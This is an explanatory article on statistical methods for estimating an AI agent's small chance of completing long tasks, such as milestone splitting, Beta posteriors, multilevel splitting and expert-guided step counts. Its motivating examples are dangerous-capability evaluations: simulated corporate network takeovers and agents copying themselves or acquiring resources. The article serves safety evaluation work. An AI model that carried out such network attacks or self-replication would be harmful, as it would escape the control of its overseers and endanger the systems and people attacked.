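# Estimating an AI agent's chance of completing a task from its success at each step

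## What is being estimated, and why not simply run the whole task?

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many turns. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a language model combined with scaffolding, the software that prompts the model repeatedly and lets it act on its surroundings, for instance by running code. Each message or action counts as one step, and a long task can take hundreds of steps. Evaluators often want to know the probability that an agent working alone completes such a task. If that probability is moderate, they can estimate it by running the task a few dozen times and counting the successes. If it is small, the count is usually zero, so they have looked for ways to estimate it from tests on parts of the task.

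The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a typical long task, a simulated attack on a corporate network called The Last Ones. It has 32 milestones (checkable intermediate results that each take many steps to reach), from the first reconnaissance to the takeover of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports ten runs for each of the strongest models, with up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the task in 3 of its 10 runs and was the first model to finish it at all. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, passed 16 milestones on average and never finished.

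One mistake in a task like this can ruin everything after it, so even a small error rate at each step greatly reduces the chance of finishing. An agent that passes each of 32 milestones with probability 90% finishes about 3% of its runs. At 95% per milestone, it finishes about 19%.

### The end-to-end success rate

The end-to-end success rate, p, is the share of full runs in which the agent completes the task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats p as a fixed, unknown number once the evaluator has fixed the agent, the task and the grading rule. Outcomes still vary from run to run because the model samples its words at random and the environment may behave differently each time. Each run succeeds with probability p, like a biased coin landing heads, so the number of successes in N independent runs follows a binomial distribution.

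The definition of p includes everything the evaluator holds fixed, including how long the agent may work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. On several benchmarks, scores kept rising well past the budgets that published evaluations normally allow. The same model can therefore have a much higher p at a hundred million tokens than at one million, and a failed run may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

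The probability p is the success rate on a single task, not an average over a benchmark. In an example from Milletarì and Kundu, three quarters of the tasks have a success rate of 20% and the rest have a success rate of 80%. The average is 35%, but no task in the set has that success rate.

### Why small values matter

The difference between a success rate of 1 in 400 and zero hardly matters for a commercial product, but it matters a good deal when checking whether an agent could mount a cyberattack or copy itself to new servers. Højmark and colleagues point out that even a low probability of success at such tasks may be unacceptable. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) note in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that before deployment, a developer may want to know the probability that an agent could set up its own infrastructure or acquire resources, but that complete successes at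 such tasks are rare.

A small chance of success matters partly because a task may be attempted many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/400, that is 22% for a hundred attempts and 92% for a thousand. The formula does not apply when attempts all fail for one shared reason. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary use: models are used so heavily that events nobody saw during development are likely to occur in deployment.

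Estimating a small p can also warn that a later model may succeed. A count of zero successes does not distinguish a p of 1 in 50 from one of 1 in 50 million, but the difference matters for predicting what the next model will do. In April 2026, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second network simulation, Cooling Tower. By May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

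### What plain repetition costs

The direct approach is to run the task N times and divide the number of successes by N. In their 2024 work on dangerous capabilities, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the end-to-end method. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the N runs, the estimates would average out to p, the agent's true chance of completing the task. This requires no assumption about how the agent completes it. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/N.

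Estimating a small success probability p by running the whole task takes many runs. An evaluator needs an average of 1/p runs to see one success. When p = 1/400, that is 400 runs, and 400 runs will still show no success 37% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one success requires 1,197 runs. Even 100 runs is a lot for a long task, and the probability that they include no successes is (399/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. In another 20% of cases there is exactly one success, and the estimate is then 1%, four times the true value. No result from 100 runs gives an estimate close to 1/400, because the estimate must be either 0 or at least 1%.

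Measuring p takes far more runs than seeing one success. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, calls an estimate good if it lies within a fraction ε of the true value. It shows that the probability of missing that target is at most σ²/(ε²p²n), where n is the number of runs and σ² = p(1 − p) is the variance of a single run. This simplifies to (1 − p)/(ε²pn), so the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² and, for rare events, to 1/p. If p = 1/400, bringing the standard error down to a tenth of p takes 39,900 runs. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, that is up to 4 trillion tokens for one task and one model.

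*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) gives a similar figure for single responses to a fixed prompt, where an event with probability around 1 in 100,000 may take on the order of a million samples. Generating that many short responses is expensive but feasible, while running an agent a million times is infeasible when each run lasts hours.

### Writing p as a product

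Suppose that a task has two milestones, that the agent must pass both in order, and that passing the second completes the task. Out of 8,000 runs, 400 pass the first milestone, and 20 of those 400 go on to pass the second. The end-to-end success rate is 20/8,000, or 1/400. It is also 400/8,000 times 20/400, which is 1/20 × 1/20. The 400 cancels. With k milestones the same cancellation gives the chain rule:

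p = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, having passed 1) × … × P(pass k, having passed 1 to k − 1)

Each factor is a step success rate, the probability that the agent gets past a given point after reaching it. The same rule holds if the steps are single messages instead of milestones.

The chain rule does not require the steps to be independent. It is an identity about counts, and it holds as long as each factor is the success rate among runs that reached that step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme example. In it, a hidden condition holds in 1 run out of 20 (say, the agent has understood the network correctly at the outset), and the agent passes both milestones when the condition holds and neither when it does not. Every run that reaches the second milestone passes it, so the chain rule correctly gives 1/20 × 1 = 1/20. An evaluator who instead measured each milestone in fresh runs, with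 the hidden condition drawn anew each time, would find 1/20 twice and report 1/400. That result is wrong because the second 1/20 is not the success rate among runs that passed the first milestone.

Measuring a step's success rate only among the runs that reach it can also change how we interpret a poor final score. In one test in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on security tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing something it had obtained earlier in the run. Checkpoints showed that the model had mostly failed to reach the state it was supposed to reuse.

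The product is useful for estimating rare successes because its factors are much larger than p. If the agent succeeds 1 time in 20 from a given point, a hundred tests there produce five successes on average and have only a 0.6% chance of producing none. The evaluator has to get the agent to that point often enough to test it. The milestone method does this by starting the agent from a prepared state with the earlier work already done. Statisticians have estimated rare probabilities from intermediate states since the early 1950s, using a method called multilevel splitting.

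### From counts to a rate

Each factor in the product still has to be estimated from a limited number of tests, and some steps will have no successes in those tests. With the raw fraction of successes as the estimate, one such step makes the whole product zero. The usual error bar does not help, because its width depends on √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed fraction and n is the number of tests. When p̂ = 0, the width is zero too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to such error bars because a hundred failures in a row would appear to prove that success is impossible. In their simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate too rarely even in less extreme cases, and only 92.5% of the time with 100 test questions. Bayesian intervals did better, though the main simulation drew the true rates from the same distribution that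 the Bayesian method assumed.

The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the evaluator believes about the rate before testing. For a success rate the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Setting α = β = 1 gives the uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Now let the agent succeed s times in n tests. The probability of that result is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s). Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, and the product is again a Beta distribution, the posterior:

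Beta(α + s, β + n − s), with mean (α + s)/(α + β + n)

The prior's parameters α and β act like successes and failures counted before any runs. A uniform prior sets both to 1, so 3 successes in 10 runs give Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 4/12.

For 0 successes in 100 tests, the posterior is Beta(1, 101), with a mean of 1/102, just under 1%. Under this posterior, the probability that the rate exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁰¹. Setting this equal to 2.5% gives x = 1 − 0.025^(1/101), or about 3.6%, which is the 97.5% upper credible bound.

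| Successes / tests | Posterior (uniform prior) | Posterior mean | 97.5% credible bound | 97.5% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 10 | Beta(4, 8) | 33% | 61% | 65% |
| 0 / 10 | Beta(1, 11) | 8.3% | 28% | 31% |
| 0 / 100 | Beta(1, 101) | 0.98% | 3.59% | 3.62% |
| 0 / 1,000 | Beta(1, 1001) | 0.10% | 0.37% | 0.37% |

The last three columns show different quantities. The posterior mean is the average of the rate under the posterior, which equals the probability that the next test succeeds. The credible bound is the value below which the posterior places 97.5% of its probability, so it depends on the prior. The confidence limit comes from a procedure that uses no prior and, whatever the true rate, gives a limit at or above that rate in at least 97.5% of repeated test series. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that a credible bound does not have this guarantee for each fixed value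 of the true rate.

In the rows without successes, the two bounds are nearly equal because their formulas differ only slightly. After n failures, the exact confidence limit at this level is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for clinical trials where no patient suffers the adverse event. The credible bound uses n + 1 instead of n because the uniform prior acts as one extra failure. This agreement depends on the prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, compared the common default priors with the rule of thumb that sets the 95% limit at 3/n after n failures, and found that only the uniform prior and one other conform to it. The choice of prior matters far more with ten tests per step and several steps to multiply than it does here.

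The first two rows fit AISI's results on The Last Ones. Ten failures by Opus 4.6 are consistent with a success rate above a quarter. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs and the earlier one finished 3, but if both had a 45% success rate, their counts would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The improvement on Cooling Tower is therefore better evidence that the model had changed.

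If an agent's true success rate is 1/400, the most likely result of 100 complete runs is no successes, as in the third row of the table, which gives an upper bound about 14 times the true rate. Under the same uniform prior, an evaluator would need 1,473 complete runs, all of them failures, to bring the bound below 1/400.

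## How do results on separate milestones become one probability?

Phuong and colleagues use four methods in order, moving to the next only when one gives no estimate. They first have the agent attempt the whole task. If it never finishes, they test it on one milestone at a time. If every test at a milestone fails, a human expert helps the agent choose its actions, and the evaluators convert the amount of help into a probability. As a last resort, they compute the probability that the language model would produce exactly the actions in a golden solution, which is one written by a human. This is a lower bound on the success rate because it counts only one route to the goal, and it can be far too low. If the solution is 500 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 90%, the result is about 10⁻²³.

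### From ten runs per milestone to a bound

The accounts by Højmark and colleagues and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues together give the following procedure for the milestone method:

1. The evaluator splits the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a set order. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for instance, the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address.
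2. For each milestone, the evaluator prepares a state in which the earlier milestones are already done. Phuong and colleagues use a golden solution for this.
3. The agent makes ten runs from each prepared state, and the evaluator counts the passes.
4. The evaluator puts a uniform prior on each milestone's success rate, independent of the others. After s passes in ten runs, the posterior is Beta(1 + s, 11 − s).
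5. The evaluator multiplies the rates and reports the mean and the 97.5% credible bound of the product.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes the first in 8 of 10 runs and the second in 3 of 10. The posteriors are Beta(9, 3) and Beta(4, 8), with means of 9/12 and 4/12. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so the estimate for the whole task is 25%. Multiplying the raw fractions would give 24%. Højmark and colleagues describe the method with raw fractions, which is equivalent to using a Beta(0, 0) prior.

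The bound is harder to calculate because the product of two Beta distributions is usually not a Beta distribution. An evaluator can estimate it by simulation, drawing one rate from each posterior, multiplying them, repeating this many thousands of times and taking the value that 97.5% of the products fall below. In the example this is about 49%. Multiplying the separate bounds for the two milestones, 94% and 61%, would give 57%, which is too high because the two rates are unlikely to both be near the top of their ranges.

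The evaluator also needs a way to tell whether the agent has passed a milestone. In their experiments, Højmark and colleagues told the agent to submit its intermediate answers at set points and marked each right or wrong. They used the same prompt for complete runs, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. But the agent knew where the milestones were, and its success rate might have differed without that guidance.

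### Why splitting the task lowers the variance

The earlier task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 1/20. In 100 complete runs, about 95 fail at the first milestone and give no information about the second. The milestone method tests each milestone 100 times, which produces about five passes at each. Its estimate might be 4/100 × 6/100, or 0.24%, close to the true 0.25%. The same researchers simulated both procedures ten million times, and the milestone estimate had 9.5 times lower variance than the estimate from complete runs.

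We can also calculate the variance exactly. With N independent tests, the observed fraction of passes at milestone i has mean pᵢ, and its square has mean pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. If the fractions at different milestones are independent, the means of their squares multiply too. The variance of the product is therefore

Var = ∏ [pᵢ² + pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N] − p²

where ∏ stands for the product over all milestones. In the example this is 0.002975² − 0.0025², or 2.60 × 10⁻⁶. For 100 complete runs the variance is p(1 − p)/N = 2.49 × 10⁻⁵, which is 9.6 times as large and agrees well with the simulation.

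Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task never increases the variance, given the same number of tests at each milestone as there would be complete runs. Their proof is easier to follow if xᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ stands for the average number of failures per pass, which is 19 when pᵢ = 1/20. They take the variance of the milestone estimate to be p² × (x₁ + … + xₖ)/N and need to show that this is at most p(1 − p)/N. Dividing both sides by p²/N leaves

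x₁ + … + xₖ ≤ 1/p − 1

Each 1/pᵢ equals 1 + xᵢ, so 1/p is the product of the terms (1 + xᵢ). Multiplying this out gives 1, plus every xᵢ, plus further terms that are never negative, so the inequality holds.

The variance formula in this proof is only a first-order approximation, although the proof presents it as exact. It leaves out all terms in 1/N² and beyond, and in the example it gives a ratio of 10.5 instead of 9.6. The conclusion survives the correction. In the same notation the exact variance is

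Var = p² × [∏ (1 + xᵢ/N) − 1]

The bracket is a polynomial in t = 1/N with no negative coefficients, so it is convex, and it equals zero at t = 0. A convex curve between two points lies on or below the straight line that joins them. At t = 1 the bracket equals 1/p − 1, so at t = 1/N it is at most (1/p − 1)/N. Multiplying by p² gives an upper bound of p(1 − p)/N, which is the variance for N complete runs.

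The two variances are equal when N = 1 or when all the difficulty lies in one milestone. For example, if the agent always passes the first milestone and passes the second 1 time in 400, splitting the task does not reduce the variance.

The factor of 9.6 also depends on how we count costs. It compares 100 complete runs with 100 tests on each half of the task, which is fair if a failing run uses up its whole budget anyway. But if the evaluator can stop a complete run as soon as it fails the first milestone, 100 complete runs cost about as much as 105 tests on half the task, because only five runs reach the second half. The milestone method needs 200 such tests. The same money would pay for about 190 complete runs, which reduces the milestone method's advantage from 9.6 to about 5. Preparing the starting states also adds to the cost, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues leave that out of their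 analysis of how many tests an evaluator needs.

### How many milestones to use

More milestones make each step easier and so reduce the variance further, but the gain soon becomes small. The table shows this for a task with equally hard milestones and an overall success rate of 1/400, using the exact formula to calculate the estimate's standard error as a percentage of the true rate.

| Milestones | Success rate at each | Standard error, 100 tests per milestone | Standard error, 400 tests in total |
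|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete runs) | 0.25% | 200% | 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% | 45% |
| 4 | 22% | 38% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 30% | 44% |
| 16 | 69% | 27% | 58% |

With 100 tests per milestone, most of the improvement comes from the first split. Similarly, in simulations by Højmark's team, eight milestones did nearly as well as sixteen. The team also found that milestones help more when the task's success rate is lower.

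In the last column the evaluator has a fixed number of tests to share out, and too many milestones make the estimate worse. Engineers who estimate the failure probability of structures face the same choice. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, show that for a fixed total number of samples, the relative variance is proportional to

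(1 − p₀) / (p₀ × (ln p₀)²)

where p₀ is the success rate at each step. This is smallest when p₀ is about 0.2, and any value between 0.1 and 0.3 does almost as well. For a task with a success rate of 1/400, that means about four milestones. The calculation assumes that every test costs the same, which is true when each test simulates a whole structure. For an agent, a test on a shorter stretch of the task is cheaper, so the best number of milestones is probably somewhat higher.

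The estimate is also more precise when the milestones are about equally hard. Two milestones with success rates of 1/20 each give 1/400 for the whole task, as do two with rates of 1/4 and 1/100. With 100 tests per milestone, the standard error is 65% of the true rate for the first pair and 102% for the second. But an evaluator who places the milestones before testing can only guess how hard each one will be.

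### Golden and resampled starting states

By the chain rule, the factor for a milestone is the success rate among the agent's own runs that have reached it. A golden solution puts the agent in a state it might never have produced itself. That state may be tidier than the agent's own work, which would make the next milestone easier, but it may also contain code in an unfamiliar style, which could make the milestone harder. In early experiments by Højmark's team, golden solutions raised some estimates and lowered others.

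For their main experiments, Højmark and colleagues therefore started the agent from its own earlier work. They ran it 100 times up to its first submission and saved the text of each run and how many of its 30 messages were left. For each test of the next milestone, they picked one of the successful runs at random and let the agent continue from there, repeating this up to the last milestone. Carrying over the message count matters because an agent that has used 25 messages on the first milestone has only five left for the second. On a task that changes files or servers, the evaluator would have to save and restore those as well. If the agent never passed a milestone, there was no successful run to continue from, so the team used a golden solution instead.

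The choice of starting state greatly changed the estimate for one task. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had to modify a small program, run it and modify it again based on the output. Seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Continuing from those seven gave an estimate of 0.1% for the whole task, with an upper bound of 0.3%, while the agent succeeded in one of 100 complete runs. When the team started the second milestone from a golden solution instead, the estimate for the whole task rose to 4.3%. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean for the first milestone is 8/102, or 7.8%, so the estimated success rate at the second milestone must have risen from about 1% to about 55%. No passes in 100 tests would also give an estimate of about 1%.

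Højmark's team took the measured 1% as the true rate and concluded that neither kind of starting state guarantees an accurate estimate. But one success in 100 runs is weak evidence about which estimate was closer. A true rate of 4.3% would produce at most one success in 100 complete runs about 7% of the time, and a true rate of 0.1% would produce at least one about 10% of the time.

The case also shows a weakness of resampling. The 100 tests of the second milestone started from only seven different states, so they contain much less information than 100 tests from 100 states. If one in seven of the agent's solutions to the first milestone is good enough to build on, the chance that none of the seven saved solutions is good enough is (6/7)⁷, or 34%. If none is, all 100 tests would fail, and more tests from the same seven states would not help. The posterior for the second milestone treats the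 tests as independent, so its upper bound is too low. Running the first milestone more often would help by supplying more starting states.

### Multilevel splitting and subset simulation

Physicists met the same problem when they designed shields against nuclear radiation. They wanted to know the probability that a particle gets through a barrier, but almost none of their simulated particles did. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, trace the solution to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris, who credited John von Neumann with the idea. The physicist sets several levels through the barrier. When a particle reaches a level, the simulation splits it into several copies, which move on independently. This leaves enough particles to estimate the probability of getting from each level to the next, and the product of these probabilities is the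 probability of getting through the barrier. Others later rediscovered this method, multilevel splitting, for problems such as the loss of data packets in telephone networks.

One variant keeps the number of particles fixed at N. At each level, it draws N starting points at random, with possible repeats, from the particles that reached that level. Højmark and colleagues resample the agent's successful runs in this way. The resulting estimate is unbiased, even though tests that share a starting state are not independent. Hodgson and colleagues attribute the proof to Amrein and Künsch.

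For an agent, this guarantee holds only if the agent cannot finish without passing every milestone in order and the evaluator restores each saved state completely. The evaluator must also multiply raw fractions, because a uniform prior shifts the estimate, and report zero if no run passes a milestone. Switching to a golden solution at that point loses the guarantee. A single unbiased estimate can still be inaccurate. Hodgson and colleagues note that the variance of this variant is harder to analyse than that of the original method, and the exact formula above, which assumes independent tests, does not cover it.

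Reliability engineers use a related method called subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001. A typical use is estimating the probability that a building sways beyond a safe limit in an earthquake. The engineer simulates, say, 1,000 random earthquakes and sets the first threshold at the amount of sway that the worst 200 exceed. The computer then makes small random changes to each of the 200 and keeps a changed earthquake only if the building still sways beyond the threshold; otherwise, it counts the previous earthquake again. This procedure, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, yields 1,000 earthquakes that all exceed the first threshold, and the worst 200 of them set the next one. Each threshold cuts the probability to a fifth, so the probability of exceeding the fourth is 1 in 625.

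Zuev and colleagues added a Bayesian calculation to subset simulation, and the milestone method uses the same one. They put a uniform prior on the probability at each level, update it to a Beta posterior and multiply the probabilities across levels. They acknowledge that this treats dependent samples as independent, so the posterior is generally narrower than the spread of estimates from repeated simulations. The same caution applies to milestones with resampled states.

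They also claim that, with uniform priors, the product of the raw fractions is the most probable value under the posterior. This is not true in general. If an agent is tested once on each of two milestones and passes both, the product of the raw fractions is 1. But the posterior density of y, the product of the two success probabilities, is 4y × ln(1/y), which is highest at y = 1/e, or about 37%.

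In subset simulation, an engineer can measure how far a building sways and set each threshold at the level that a chosen share of the simulated samples exceeds. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, prove that with many samples this is as precise as using fixed thresholds in the best possible places. Evaluators of agents usually have no such measure of how close a run is to success, so they place the milestones by judgement. Subset simulation also uses small random changes to keep producing new samples beyond a threshold. Evaluators have no counterpart to these changes, so when they resample, they can only reuse states that the agent has already reached.

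Some properties of a language model's output, such as length and repetition, do have a natural scale. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use subset simulation to estimate how often a random prompt makes a model write an extremely long or repetitive response. They can raise the threshold for either property step by step, and they report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. The result depends on how they generate the prompts, and they warn against reading it as the rate in ordinary use.

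Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply multilevel splitting to the activations of small models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ that a model will choose a particular next token. They draw the activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so their estimate is unbiased only to the extent that the fit is correct. Golden solutions have the same problem because they stand in for states the agent would have reached by itself.

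The thresholds in subset simulation are also nested by definition. A building that has swayed by 30 centimetres must have swayed by 20, but an agent may find the right answer without passing one of the milestones, or pass them in a different order. The milestone method gives no credit for such runs. Højmark and colleagues think this is why the method gave low estimates when they compared it with complete runs judged only by their final answers.

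## How can an expert's judgement of each step be turned into a success rate?

Milestones work poorly when an agent can do the parts of a task in almost any order, as when it fixes bugs in a large program, or when it never passes one of the milestones. The evaluator can then look at single messages instead. An expert reads several messages that the agent might send next and decides which would make progress, and so guides the agent through the task. The evaluator then has to work out how likely the agent was to complete the task without the expert.

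### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues call their version of this expert best-of-N. It works as follows:

1. Whenever it is the agent's turn, the evaluator samples N possible next messages, or continuations, from the language model instead of one.
2. The evaluator removes duplicates and sorts the rest by the probability that the model gives to the whole message, with the most probable first.
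3. The expert reads down the list and takes the first continuation that they expect to make progress. The agent carries it out and the next step begins.
4. If the expert took the continuation at rank i, the evaluator charges the agent log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help.
5. At the end of the task, the evaluator adds up the bits and converts a total of b bits into a success rate of 2⁻ᵇ. This is the same as multiplying a factor of 1/(i(i + 1)) for every step.

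| Rank of the chosen continuation | Bits of help | Factor in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 1/30 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1/110 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 1/272 |

If the expert takes ranks 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a four-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or 1/288.

The formula comes from information theory. To tell someone which item on a list you have chosen, you need about −log₂(q) bits if they expected that item with probability q. Phuong and colleagues assign rank i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), which equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1). In the sum over all ranks, everything cancels except the first term, so the probabilities sum to 1. Højmark and colleagues add that this choice spreads the probability more evenly than 1/2ⁱ, under which rank 16 would get 1/65,536.

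The ranking also tends to place long messages low, because the probability of a whole message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A message of 20 tokens at 90% each has a probability of about 12%. One of 200 tokens at 95% each has a probability of about 1 in 30,000, even though each token is more probable. A useful long program may therefore rank below several short commands that do nothing.

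### Why trivial steps ruin the estimate

The top continuation counts as one bit even if every continuation on the list would have worked. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an agent that has found a bug in a program, after which the evaluator also asks it to print "hello world". The agent will almost certainly manage that, so its true success rate hardly changes, but the extra bit halves the estimate. Ten such steps divide the estimate by 1,024.

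No formula that uses only the number of bits can give the right success rate for every task. Suppose an easy task takes 5 bits and a hard one takes 15. Adding ten trivial steps to the easy task brings it to 15 bits too, but it is still easier than the hard one. The formula would wrongly give both tasks the same success rate.

Changing the probabilities assigned to the ranks does not solve the problem either, and Højmark and colleagues expect it to help only slightly. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so a factor close to 1 for rank 1 leaves little for the other ranks. Even with a factor of 0.9 for rank 1, a hundred trivial steps would reduce the estimate to about 1 in 38,000.

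The average factor shows how large the error is on steps of different difficulty. Let f be the share of the model's continuations that are useful. Suppose that usefulness is independent of rank and that the list is long enough for the expert always to find a useful one. The expert then takes rank i with probability f(1 − f)^(i−1), and the average factor is the sum of f(1 − f)^(i−1)/(i(i + 1)) over all ranks.

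| Share of useful continuations | Average factor, expert best-of-N | Average factor if rank 1 were free |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% | 93% |
| 50% | 31% | 61% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 17% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 1.9% |

Under these assumptions, expert best-of-N is nearly right on very hard steps and too low by a factor of two on trivial ones. Long tasks contain many easy steps, and thirty of them make the estimate too low by a factor of about a billion. The last column shows a possible correction, which subtracts one bit from each step's bit count. This fixes the estimate for easy steps but makes hard ones look almost twice as likely to succeed as they are.

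In practice, usefulness and rank are related, because a capable model tends to give better continuations a higher probability. This makes the rank even harder to interpret. A useful continuation at rank 2 might have a probability of 40% or 1%, but the factor is 1/6 in both cases.

### The correct weight

Højmark and colleagues trace the problem to importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. Instead of sampling from the true distribution p, in which the event almost never happens, the evaluator samples from another distribution q, in which it happens often, and corrects each result with a weight:

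E_p[X] = E_q[w(x) × X], where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

Here X is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, p describes the agent working alone, and q describes the agent with the expert's help. If the expert makes a run ten times as likely, that run should count a tenth as much.

If a step has ten equally likely continuations, three of them useful, and an expert picks one of those three at random, then each useful continuation has a probability of 1/10 without the expert and 1/3 with the expert. Its weight is therefore 3/10, the share of continuations that are useful. If the continuations are not equally likely, the useful ones have a total probability of U, and the expert picks among them in proportion to the model's probabilities, then q(x) = p(x)/U and the weight is U. On a trivial step, U is close to 1, but the factor in expert best-of-N cannot exceed 1/2.

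The weight of a whole run is the product of the weights of its steps, so small errors at each step build up over a long run. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid errors in the weights by using a second language model where Phuong's team uses an expert. They adjust the parameters of a small model until it often produces the rare output they want to study. Because p and q are then both language models, the researchers can calculate the probability of every output under each, and they have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. With a human expert, q is unknown, because nobody can say how likely the expert was to pick some other message.

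Under importance sampling, a run that fails despite the expert's help has an X of 0, so it should count as a zero in the average. Højmark and colleagues left such runs out of their test of expert best-of-N because a probability of zero would correspond to an infinite number of bits, which an average cannot include. Averaging the probabilities instead avoids this problem. Leaving the failed runs out pushes the estimate up.

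### The Expert Completion Ratio

The same researchers proposed a replacement in 2024, the Expert Completion Ratio, in which the expert estimates the share of useful continuations directly. The procedure is as follows:

1. At each step, the evaluator samples N continuations and keeps any duplicates. The researchers used N = 10. They sorted the messages by how predictable the model found them, but only to make them easier to read, because the order does not affect the result.
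2. The expert counts how many of the N continuations make progress. Call this number s.
3. The expert picks the best of them, and the agent continues from there.
4. The evaluator gives the step's success rate a Beta prior and updates it with s successes and N − s failures. The researchers set α = β = 1/50, a very weak prior that still leaves a slight chance of failure when all ten continuations make progress.
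5. When the agent has finished the task, the evaluator multiplies the rates of all the steps and reports the mean and an upper credible bound, as in the milestone method.

The researchers repeated this three times for each task and averaged the results, counting an unfinished run as zero.

The duplicates have to stay in because they show how likely the model is to send each message. Suppose nine of the ten samples are the same correct command and the tenth is wrong. The expert counts 9 out of 10. In expert best-of-N, the list would shrink to two entries with the correct command at the top, and the factor would be 1/2. If instead nine samples are the same wrong command and one is right, the expert counts 1 out of 10. In expert best-of-N, the right command would probably be at rank 2, with a factor of 1/6. The count is nine times as high in the first case as in the second, but the expert best-of-N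 factor is only three times as high.

Here is a worked example for a task of six steps:

| Step | Useful continuations out of 10 | Raw fraction | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.898 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.799 |
| **Whole task** | | **0.432** | **0.428** |

Each posterior mean is (s + 0.02)/10.04, so with this prior the result is almost the same as the product of the raw fractions. For the same task, expert best-of-N would give at most 1/64, or 1.6%, even if the expert took the first continuation every time. The three steps at which every continuation was useful would alone divide the best-of-N estimate by eight.

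The estimate of 43% is still quite uncertain, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.13. Most of that uncertainty comes from the fourth step, where six out of ten could easily have been four or eight. The posterior also covers only the path that the expert took, which is one reason to do more than one run.

The Expert Completion Ratio can produce very small estimates from few samples. If each of six steps has a useful share of 10%, the agent completes the task once in a million runs, which is too rare for an evaluator to measure directly. A finished run with the expert needs only 60 samples, ten per step. But the expert can continue only if at least one sample is useful, and 35% of the time none of the ten is. Only about 8% of the assisted runs would therefore reach the end. With three runs, there is a 79% chance that none finishes, which makes the estimate zero. Counting unfinished runs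 as zeros is still correct, because leaving them out would raise the average estimate for a single such step from 10% to 15%.

### If the agent can recover from a failed move

Suppose the expert judges that 3 of 10 continuations make progress. The calculation then treats each of the other seven as making it impossible for the agent to complete the task. The researchers name this as one of two doubtful assumptions behind the method.

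The assumption can make the estimate much too low. For a task of five steps with a success rate of 0.3 at each, the estimate is 0.3⁵, or 0.0024. If a useless message does no harm and the agent may retry each step once, the chance of passing a step is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. The chance of completing the task is then 0.51⁵, or 0.035, which is 14 times as high. With two retries per step, the chance of completing the task is 0.12.

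Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProcessBench* that an agent cannot undo some errors, such as sending a mistaken email or deleting an important file. Other errors may undo only part of the agent's work, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that the chance of eventual success depends heavily on how much each failure erases.

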